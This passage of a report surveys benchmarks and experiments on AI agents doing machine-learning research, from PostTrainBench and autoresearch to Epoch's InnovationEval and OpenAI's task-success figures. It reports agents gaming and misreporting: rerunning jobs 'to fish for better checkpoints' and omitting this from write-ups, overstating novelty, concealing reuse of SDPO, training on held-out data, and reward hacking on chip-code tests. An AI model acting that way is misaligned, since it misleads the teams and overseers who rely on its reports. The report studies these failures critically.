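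The agent must train models with one established software package and may not write its own training program. It also has to complete a small trial before any full run, a rule that would probably have saved Opus 4.5 nearly six hours. After training, it runs the real test, reads 15 randomly chosen answers, and decides whether each main type of failure comes from the data, the training or the format of the prompt. It then logs what it did and why, for use in later cycles.

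The harness raised the average on PostTrainBench in all three combinations that Yu and colleagues tried. OpenCode is a general-purpose open-source harness.

| Model and underlying harness | Without AutoTrainess | With AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1% | 19.6% |

The open-weight DeepSeek model gained the most. With the stored procedures, it did about as well as GPT-5.4 did without them in the same underlying harness. A team that cannot use a frontier lab's model, or does not want the lab to see its work, could make up much of the difference by downloading the procedures.

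The gain for GPT-5.4 in Codex is less certain. Rank and colleagues had measured the same combination at 20.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between repeated runs. Yu and colleagues measured it at 23.2% before adding their harness, using an H20, a slower Nvidia chip. The two baselines differ by three points, nearly as much as the harness added. The improvement was also uneven, with the score rising almost nine points on the smallest Qwen3 model and falling one point on Gemma 3.

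Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the harness, one at a time, for GPT-5.4's work on the larger Qwen3 model. The full harness scored 32.6% and plain Codex 26.7%. The score fell to 29.1% without the data procedures, 24.1% without the log and planning, 24.0% without the evaluation procedures, and 20.2% without the training scripts. The last three scores are lower than plain Codex's. One likely reason is that the parts rely on each other. For example, the training scripts save finished models in a standard place, and without them more of the agent's attempts to run the test failed. These results are for one base model, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

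Expertise in this form is easy to spread. Any number of teams can copy a rule to run a small trial first, whereas an engineer who has learned to do so has to be hired and can work for only one employer at a time. But most of what AutoTrainess stores is good procedure, such as checking the format, changing one thing at a time and keeping notes. It gives the agent little help in deciding which ideas are worth trying. With AutoTrainess, the agent trained and then tested a model 111 times, and seven of those attempts produced an improvement that it kept. Plain Codex managed five out of 86.

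The agent also needs to be good enough to follow the procedures. Yu and colleagues tried smaller models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and found that they performed poorly. The best result with the harness is still only about half the score of the developers' own versions.

### Giving agents money to spend

PostTrainBench gives every agent the same chip and base model, but real teams have to decide what to buy. FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published in October 2026, tests that decision by giving an agent a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for each of 21 tasks. The tasks cover language-model training, efficiency, images and sound, computer use, text processing, and mathematics and games.

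The agent works for 12 hours on an ordinary computer with no AI chip, but it can rent chips from cloud companies, buy data, and pay for the output of other AI models. At the H100 prices that Rank and colleagues quote, $10 buys three to four hours on one chip, and $200 buys roughly 70 hours. The agent sees a description of the task and a few sample questions. It submits a working model, which Induction Labs runs on a machine with no internet connection and scores on a large hidden test, making it much harder to train on the answers.

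According to *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), a human researcher scored 56.0 with $10 per task and 66.1 with $200. On the same budgets, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.4 and 58.8, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 25.5 and 29.6. The twentyfold budget increase added 13 points for Opus 5.5, 10 for the human, and only 4 for Kimi, which was evidently limited mainly by skill.

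EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) adds that Opus 5.5 scored 52.4 with $50. Its score therefore rose by an average of about three points per doubling of the budget, both from $10 to $50 and from $50 to $200, with no sign of levelling off in this range.

In 28% of runs, the agents went beyond adjusting an existing model and either added newly trained parts to a pretrained model or trained a new one from scratch. They also approached the same task in quite different ways. In a task about generating screenshots, the highest-scoring agent fine-tuned an image generator with LoRA, while other strong entries had a language model write a program that drew the picture. Choosing between such approaches takes some research judgement. The agents in PostTrainBench had shown little of it, relying almost entirely on supervised fine-tuning. The newer models may be better at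 this, or the more varied tasks may have required a wider range of approaches.

Induction Labs had defined what counted as success on the hidden test, so agents did not have to decide that themselves. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes an unrelated benchmark of the same name, from the start-up Synthetic Sciences, in which agents must devise their own measures of progress. None of the five models tested on it, including Claude Fable 5.2, reached the high-performance level on any of its 25 problems.

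In Induction Labs' version, spending more can make up for missing expertise. If the trend between $50 and $200 is smooth, Opus 5.5 would need about $110 per task to match what the human achieved with $10, or eleven times as much. The extra $100 is worth spending on a small fine-tuning job, since an hour of the researcher's time probably costs more. But at the same ratio, a training run that an expert could do for $10 million would cost $110 million, and hiring the expert would be far cheaper.

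## Automated trial and error on training code

Claude Opus 4.5 had time for only three training runs when it taught Gemma 3 to write Python. With five-minute runs, an agent could try about a hundred ideas overnight. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a small program for doing this, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), in March 2026. Many groups have since used or adapted it.

Three files matter. The first prepares the data and scores the result, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains all the training code, including the architecture, hyperparameters and method for updating the parameters, and the agent may rewrite any of it. The third holds plain-English instructions for the agent and is the only one a person edits.

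The agent's task is to improve the pretraining of a very small language model. The score is the average number of bits per byte on text the model did not train on, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. A byte adds one bit to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and two bits if the model gave it one quarter, so a lower score means better prediction.

Suppose the best version so far scores 0.9900. The agent reads the code and the log of past experiments, then halves the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update). The model now gets about twice as many updates in its five minutes of training and scores 0.9870, so the agent keeps the change. Next it adds two layers. The larger model learns more from each update but completes fewer of them and scores 0.9885, so the agent goes back to the previous version. Its third idea needs more memory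 than the chip has, and the run crashes. The agent logs the failure and tries something else. It runs about twelve such experiments an hour.

In Karpathy's own test, an agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 helpful changes, according to *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to match GPT-2 on the CORE tests fell by about 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026). Tobias Lütke, who runs Shopify, reported a 19% gain on a company model after 37 experiments in one night.

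The agent achieved the 11% improvement on code that an expert had already tuned, but a recent change of data had cut training time by more. On the leaderboard of *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the project whose training code autoresearch simplifies, switching to a different public dataset cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%. Autoresearch would not have allowed that change, because the agent may not edit the file that handles the data.

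Some of the 20 changes may also have been kept because of lucky scores. Suppose that none of the 700 had any effect and the scores varied only by chance. The second run would have a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third one in three, and so on. A rule that kept every change with a new best score would then keep about six useless ones. The speed-up on the larger model is better evidence, since a lucky score on one model should not make another train faster.

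### Comparison with classical search

Critics told Karpathy that this was just AutoML, a family of automatic tuning methods that AI labs had used for years. He replied that an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from its experiments is far more powerful. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the autoresearch model.

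In classical hyperparameter search, a person lists the settings and the allowed range for each, and a statistical rule chooses which combination to try next, without writing any code. One such rule, TPE, proposes values that are more typical of the best runs so far than of the rest. Another, CMA-ES, samples from a bell-shaped distribution around promising settings, then moves and reshapes the distribution as results come in.

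Ferreira and colleagues gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one chip, split into five-minute trials. They repeated everything three times. Software extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's training file, and the researchers chose their ranges. Some of the language models could only change those 14 settings, while others could rewrite the whole file. Every method started from Karpathy's version, which scores about 0.991.

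| Method | Best bits per byte (average of three) | Spread between repeats | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Random choice of settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
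| CMA-ES with advice from Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| CMA-ES with advice from Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

The paper concludes that code editing narrowed the gap to classical search without closing it. That fits Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, which finished 0.0046 behind TPE. But Opus 4.6 finished 0.0002 behind, about a tenth of the spread between repeats, so on this evidence it tied with TPE.

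The language model that could only choose settings did worse than random choice. It rarely ran out of memory, but it made tiny adjustments and stayed close to its starting settings. TPE and CMA-ES keep a running statistical summary of every trial, whereas the language model had to work out the pattern from a list of past results.

The best method combined the two. CMA-ES ran the search, and in 30% of trials a language model received its proposal and internal state and could change the proposal. In one case, the language model changed the number of sequences handled at a time from 61 to 64, a power of two, which suits the hardware better. Even a model with 0.8 billion parameters was good enough for this role. But when Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the choices, the average score worsened to 0.9902.

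The comparison understates what a full agent can do, because the language models had no tools and could not look anything up, and stronger models now exist. On the other hand, it ignores the time the models spent writing. For a small team, the result means that tuning a known list of settings was already easy to automate. Agents can also make changes that are not on any list, and they spare the team from writing one.

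### How much identical runs differ

Three repeats are too few to rank agents reliably. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), agents improved a program that predicts late flights with a standard method based on decision trees. The main comparison paired each of three agents with two language models, and each pairing did the same job 52 times. The score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. The starting code scored 0.7148.

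The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. A team that compared two pairings with three runs each would pick the worse one 28 to 44% of the time. Telling them apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A benchmark with 75 competitions averages out some of this noise, but a single run on a team's own problem does not.

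Repeating the job is still worthwhile. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the typical score by 0.0081. The rejection step matters because ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Some had trained on examples meant only for checking progress. This improved their scores even on the hidden test, because those examples came from the same year as the test, so the hidden test alone would not have exposed the violation. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

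### From two hours to nine days

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, compared agents with human experts in RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven research-engineering tasks such as making a training script faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

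The lines crossed because agents and people used their time differently. An agent could write and test an idea in minutes, while a person needed much of the first two hours to understand the code. But the agents of 2024 soon stopped making progress, so the best way to use a long time budget was to start again several times and keep the best result. That approach has sharply diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 attempts is about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and doubling the number of attempts adds only 0.3. A person who keeps working on one attempt can build on what they have learned.

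The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a set loss as efficiently as possible. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled to reproduce the contest's known improvements, even with detailed hints.

By May 2026, agents were setting records. The company Prime Intellect entered two of them in a track that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer (the method for updating the parameters) and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

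People intervened about 100 times to help the agents, which could also read new human entries as they appeared. When the rules required original ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. Opus also lost about 22 hours of its first session because it kept stopping to ask for directions, against its instructions.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested 18 models without internet access and gave each run eight chips. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was by then 2,600. To claim a result, an agent had to train the model eight times with fixed seeds and beat the target by a margin expected by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

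| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Time to best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |

Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after one day and later doubled that, so the best agents no longer stop improving after a few hours. The comparison with humans differs from RE-Bench's because the human record came from many people building on each other's work with no common time limit. The scores also somewhat overstate the agents' performance because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model typically differed by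 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point.

GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's entries, and 3,234 in August without that access. The difference suggests how much public ideas help, but access to them explains only part of it, because GPT-5.5 also had far more compute and human help in May.

Most models proposed similar improvements but differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or mistook a bug in their own code for a flaw in the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique that way. The best models repeated borderline tests with three seeds and retried failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made results worse individually but better together. Some agents had clearly become better at this kind of research judgement,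 but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

### An agent that rewrites its own search

An agent can apply the same loop to its own harness. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco, the company that made AIDE.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a set of tasks, such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and past results and proposes a rewrite of that code. The system runs the rewritten agent on all the tasks, scores its solutions on data the agent never sees, and keeps the rewrite only if the average score beats the best so far. The language models stay the same throughout. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the changes, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash does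 the tasks.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The starting agent searched greedily, as AIDE does, and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent chooses among five general strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, usually picking those that have worked but sometimes returning to the others. Every five steps, it takes the best program so far and tries to improve it with a different strategy. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments.

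Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agent on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites: MLE-bench Lite (a set of Kaggle competitions), a set of programming-contest puzzles, a set of problems from research code, and a weather-forecasting task unlike the selection tasks. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four. However, an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on the Kaggle and weather tasks.

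On a separate set of 38 tests, the agents wrote faster low-level chip code, and the researchers checked whether the speed-up carried over to real training. The share of cases with reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%, only about three more cases out of 38 than the final agent's.

Better research agents might also be better at improving research agents, which could accelerate progress. To test this, the team put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered one. Over three runs each, they averaged 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell apart.

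AIDE² replaces some scarce expertise with compute, but the outer loop in its main run used the agent that Weco had spent two years building. Weco's expertise was therefore an input as well as the standard of comparison.

### A cheap run and a trustworthy number

The loop needs experiments that use little enough compute to repeat many times. Hugging Face tried it on a harder problem, choosing the training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text. Each run took about 38 hours, and the agent trained 19 models on a budget of 11,000 GPU-hours. Each model therefore took nearly 600 GPU-hours, about 7,000 times as much as a five-minute autoresearch run. With runs this large, an agent has to plan each experiment more carefully instead of trying things blindly.

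The agent's best mixture raised the average score on ten tests from 58.8% to 62.8%. Five researchers had spent months on the previous mixture, and the project had used more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The agent's work cost a twentieth as much, but it started from data the researchers had collected, so the two costs don't cover the same work.

The loop also needs a score that measures the right thing, and here the agent lost several experiments to a faulty grader. On a science test, the grader accepted the answer "B" but rejected "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation. The agent first changed the training data to encourage shorter answers, and eventually read the grading code and found the fault. Under the original grader, its fifth experiment scored 64.6% on that test, against 69.2% for the baseline. With the grader corrected, the experiment scored 77.6% and the baseline 76.0%, so a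 change that had looked harmful was slightly helpful.

A loop that keeps whatever raises the score will do so whether or not the grader is correct. The agent deserves credit for finding the error, but it could do so only because people had let it read the grading code. They had also blocked it from editing that code, which removed the easiest way to cheat.

### Whether small gains survive at large scale

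Five-minute runs favor changes that work best in the first five minutes of training. A setting that speeds up early learning may make no difference, or even do harm, after a month of training. Some problems do not appear in short runs. The SmolLM3 data-loading fault, for example, depended on the planned length of training.

Karpathy's 20 changes carried over from 12 layers to 24, but the larger model still trains in under two hours on eight chips. The best example of a gain that carried over to much larger models is Muon, the optimizer that gave SmolLM3's developers trouble. It began as a human entry in the nanoGPT speedrun, and Moonshot and Zhipu later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 (METR, 2026).

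Muon may be an exception among the speedrun's improvements. METR reviewed 77 records set in the main track between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Most of the gain came from fairly routine changes, such as adopting a newly released software library. Four of the records are credited to an agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as deep, although recent human entries were not much different. METR also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the biggest efficiency gains in AI came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. An agent could find many tricks that help only small models without making large ones any more efficient.

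None of these experiments tested an agent's discoveries in a frontier-scale training run. Karpathy proposes having agents tune small models, then testing the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. That is sensible, but each step up in size costs more. SmolLM3's full training took about 200,000 GPU-hours. Testing one idea with a tenth of that compute would cost about $60,000 at Karpathy's price of $3 per GPU-hour, and a two-day search can produce twenty ideas.

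## Inventing a new training method

The agents in the nanoGPT speedrun mostly adapted and tuned known techniques. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a new one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and told them to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. At Karpathy's price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $9,000 of compute per agent.

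The agents had no internet access and had to do the whole project themselves, including thinking of ideas, writing the code, running and analysing the experiments, and deciding when to stop. Epoch then compared their results with a technique human researchers had published in January 2026, in a paper neither model had seen in training.

### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces the technique, a form of reinforcement learning, and compares it with a standard method called GRPO. A model trained with GRPO answers each practice problem several times, and each answer earns a reward, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

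If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. Every token in a right answer then gets a credit of 0.75, and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.25. Even if a program has only one wrong character, all its tokens get the same penalty, so the model gets no indication of where the mistake was. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

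The software that checks an answer often returns more than a pass or a fail. A program that crashes, for example, usually produces an error message with the line number and the type of error. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) uses this feedback. In one case, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote a function that included n, and the feedback was that it should leave n out.

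The same model then received the question again, this time with the feedback. It calculated how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer, without writing a new one. Most of the probabilities hardly changed, but they fell for the part of the code that made the list run up to n. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities without the feedback move towards the ones it had with the feedback.

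Each token's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the faulty token from 0.9 to 0.1. Its credit is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. A token whose probability stays the same gets log(1), which is zero, so the method mainly penalizes the mistake.

Distillation normally means training one model to imitate another, usually stronger, model. SDPO uses the same model as both teacher and student but gives the feedback only to the teacher, so no stronger model is needed. If one of the student's other attempts at the problem succeeded, the teacher is also given that solution. This adds little to the training time, because the teacher only scores the student's existing answer, which is much faster than writing a new one.

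SDPO improves on GRPO by a useful but fairly ordinary amount. On 131 programming-contest problems, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many practice answers. Hübotter and colleagues compared the two methods on science questions and tool use as well, using two models and five hours of training per run. SDPO did better in seven of the ten comparisons and worse in three.

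### Why an unseen paper is a good yardstick

An agent cannot recite a method it has never seen, and the SDPO paper proves that an improvement was possible. It also seems that people who followed the public research could have found the idea. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), which appeared within weeks of the SDPO paper, also trains a model to answer as well on its first attempt as it does after a critique.

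An agent also had room to match or beat SDPO with a different method. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that self-distillation of this kind can settle on a model worse than the best one available, and proposes a replacement.

The standard is still demanding. Researchers try many ideas that fail and mostly publish the ones that work, so an agent that falls short of a published technique may be no worse than a typical researcher who uses 3,000 GPU-hours on a new idea.

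### Results, and the cost of slower training

Neither agent's technique came close to SDPO. Fable 5's did not improve performance. Sol's improved it slightly, apparently because it copied earlier methods that Sol had access to. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the figure fell to 15%.

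Suppose that after ten hours of training, the baseline scores 40% and the paper's technique scores 50%. An agent's technique finishes at 43.5%, which is 35% of the paper's ten-point gain, but it needs twenty hours because each training step takes twice as long. After ten hours, it has reached only 41.5%, or 15% of the gain. Training the baseline for another ten hours might have helped just as much, so a team with a fixed amount of compute should judge the technique by the 15%.

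### How the best of many runs looks like progress

When the agents struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training jobs and benefited from the random variation between runs. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of its measurements, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its own write-up.

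The SDPO paper gives an idea of how much an agent can gain this way. Hübotter and colleagues trained with three random seeds, and the standard error they report for the 48.8% result implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between runs, though three runs allow only a rough estimate. If an agent runs a useless technique ten times and the scores vary around the baseline's average by that amount, the best score will be nearly 2 points too high on average, or about a quarter of SDPO's 7.6-point gain. The Kaggle agents that picked their luckiest programs overestimated their scores for the same reason.

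So an agent that reported only its best run could appear to beat Sol's adjusted 15% with a technique that did nothing. The budget of 3,000 GPU-hours also allowed many attempts, since it would be enough for about 125 of the paper's science runs at about 24 GPU-hours each.

Choosing the best result can be fair when it benefits every method being compared. In their science tests, Hübotter and colleagues report the highest score that each run reached for both SDPO and GRPO, so both benefit. The agents' reruns helped only their own techniques.

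People can also make this mistake by accident. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* points out that the improvements Karpathy's agent found included changes to the random seed, which can only help by luck. Epoch thinks the reruns in InnovationEval were probably reward hacking, but is unsure how far they reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. These reruns are harder to spot than the cheating in PostTrainBench, where some agents trained on the test questions, because each score can come from a real run and still mislead.

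The agents also exaggerated how original their work was. In both write-ups, they described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but left out that the techniques were unhelpful, already known, or both.

### Agents that had seen the answer

By the time Epoch finished its report, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1. Both models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch still ran the task with them, but it could now test only whether the models could make the technique work, not whether they could invent it.

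Astra got the highest score, using a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account of the method did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got bad results in several experiments and gave up. It then presented as its main innovation a different change that contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published result.

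Giving the agents the idea did not close the gap. These tests therefore suggest that execution is also an obstacle, at least for a technique that is new and easy to get slightly wrong. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and that may still be right.

The paper shows several ways a good idea can look like a bad one. The teacher has to change slowly or stay fixed during training. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1%, five points below GRPO, and training eventually broke down. Quoting the student's failed attempt in the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%, even though it sounds helpful. Model size also matters, because the teacher has to be good at learning from feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5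 billion parameters, so an agent that first tried the idea on a very small model to save compute would have had good reason to drop it.

A mistake of this kind would produce negative results like the ones that led Fable 5.1 to give up. Getting the code right is execution, but suspecting the code before rejecting the idea takes research judgement. Weaker models in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests had the same trouble.

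Hübotter and colleagues published their code, so a small team could download it, as could anyone else. Epoch's agents did not have that advantage. A team that only wants to catch up can often skip inventing a method and most of the work of reimplementing it.

### How far the result generalises

InnovationEval has so far covered only one technique in a small number of runs, and the agents might have done better or worse with a different paper. Outside testers also may not have had access to Fable 5's full ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the public version refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, writes that a safeguard on machine-learning work could make the model handle requests more conservatively without telling the user. If that happened during Epoch's runs, the scores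 understate what the model could do.

A second experiment, by Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton, supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the experiment, explains that most tests of AI research use narrow problems where success is easy to verify. The team instead took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, had an agent write its own paper on each, and asked the original authors to grade the results. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report, the agent was built on Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of compute per paper. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network.

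The authors scored the agent's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors. It also caught some of its own fabrications, and the team saw no reward hacking, so misleading reruns are not inevitable. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not backtrack when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It kept narrowing its claims until they meant very little, and it left much of its time and compute unused. Some researchers told *Nature* that a stricter harness would fix part of this.

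Both experiments used models that are no longer the best. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 has since set a record on Epoch's index of general capability, scoring higher than the earlier trend predicted. A record on that index does not guarantee success at research. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included a test of six models on the organisation's own work, and neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

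Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they call progress exceptionally fast and say recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have. Epoch plans to repeat the test with other papers. Achieving 15 per cent of one paper's gain is a poor result for October 2026, but it is a weak basis for predicting how models will do a year later.

### What a team without experts would have concluded

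Suppose a start-up with no reinforcement-learning specialist had commissioned these two projects. It would have received two detailed reports, each describing a new technique and an improved score, and would probably have concluded that both agents had succeeded. It might then have adopted Fable 5's technique, which does not help, or Sol's, which slows training. If Sol's technique doubled the training time, a $1 million run would cost $2 million, for a gain that known methods could perhaps have achieved. Later experiments would also start from the wrong version. The exaggerated novelty would matter less, since a team that wants a better model has little reason to care whether the method is new.

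The start-up could catch some of this with simple rules. It could choose the random seeds in advance, train with the baseline and the new technique on every seed, and compare the averages at equal training time. Prime Intellect's eight-seed rule is a strict version of this. The start-up could also have the agent remove each part of the technique in turn to see which parts help. These checks use more compute, but none takes rare expertise once someone has thought of them.

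False failures are harder to catch. If a bug in an agent's code makes self-distillation perform worse, repeating the experiment with different seeds will confirm the worse results without revealing the bug, and the team will abandon a good idea. Epoch knew that SDPO could work because it had the published paper. A team working on a new problem has no such paper, so it needs someone who finds the failure suspicious.

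The team also cannot simply hand the checking to another AI. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared an automated reviewer with reviewers who had access to the code and data, using papers written by agents, and concluded that the automated reviewer could not be trusted by itself. Access to the working files matters because a problem may not show in the paper's text. In InnovationEval, the clearest evidence about the reruns was in the agents' own notes.

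Experts also have trouble comparing training methods. Vinitsky (2026) writes in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that reinforcement learning researchers have no consistent statistical procedures for comparing methods and no agreed way to turn benchmark scores into a ranking. Vinitsky thinks this is why they still rely on variants of PPO, a method from around 2016, despite a decade of proposed replacements. A small team can download dozens of those replacements for free, but it still has to work out which would improve its own model.

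## Agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Frontier labs have the experts that the start-up lacked, and enough chips to check whether a gain is real. Their agents work on the companies' next models rather than on test problems. Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published such evidence in the autumn of 2026. They measured different things, mostly without outside checks, and all three sell the kind of agent they measured.

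### Tasks that researchers hand over

OpenAI tracks how often agents finish the work its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

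OpenAI had described its method in September, when it published an earlier set of success rates in *Research acceleration* (2026). The tasks came from researchers' everyday use of coding agents rather than from a designed test. OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI agent classified each outcome. The analysis covered only tasks with some hard evidence of the outcome. OpenAI dropped uncertain cases and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

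Dropping the uncertain cases could substantially inflate the success rate. If a third of all tasks had unclear outcomes and all of those had failed, a reported success rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of about 31%. The rule probably also favours work with a checkable result, such as repairing a program, over open-ended analysis.

The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices changed during the year. As The Rundown AI notes, the rise could reflect stronger models, people learning which tasks suit an agent, or both. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every month would have separated the two effects.

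Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring a run mostly involves reading logs and comparing them with what is expected, while serving code has to be both correct and very fast, on chips that many requests share.

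OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a step towards the automated researcher it wants by March 2028. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition requires only that the system can do such tasks, and it allows for help, so it is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than one day. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Such an intern still needs a supervisor who can define the task and notice when it is going wrong.

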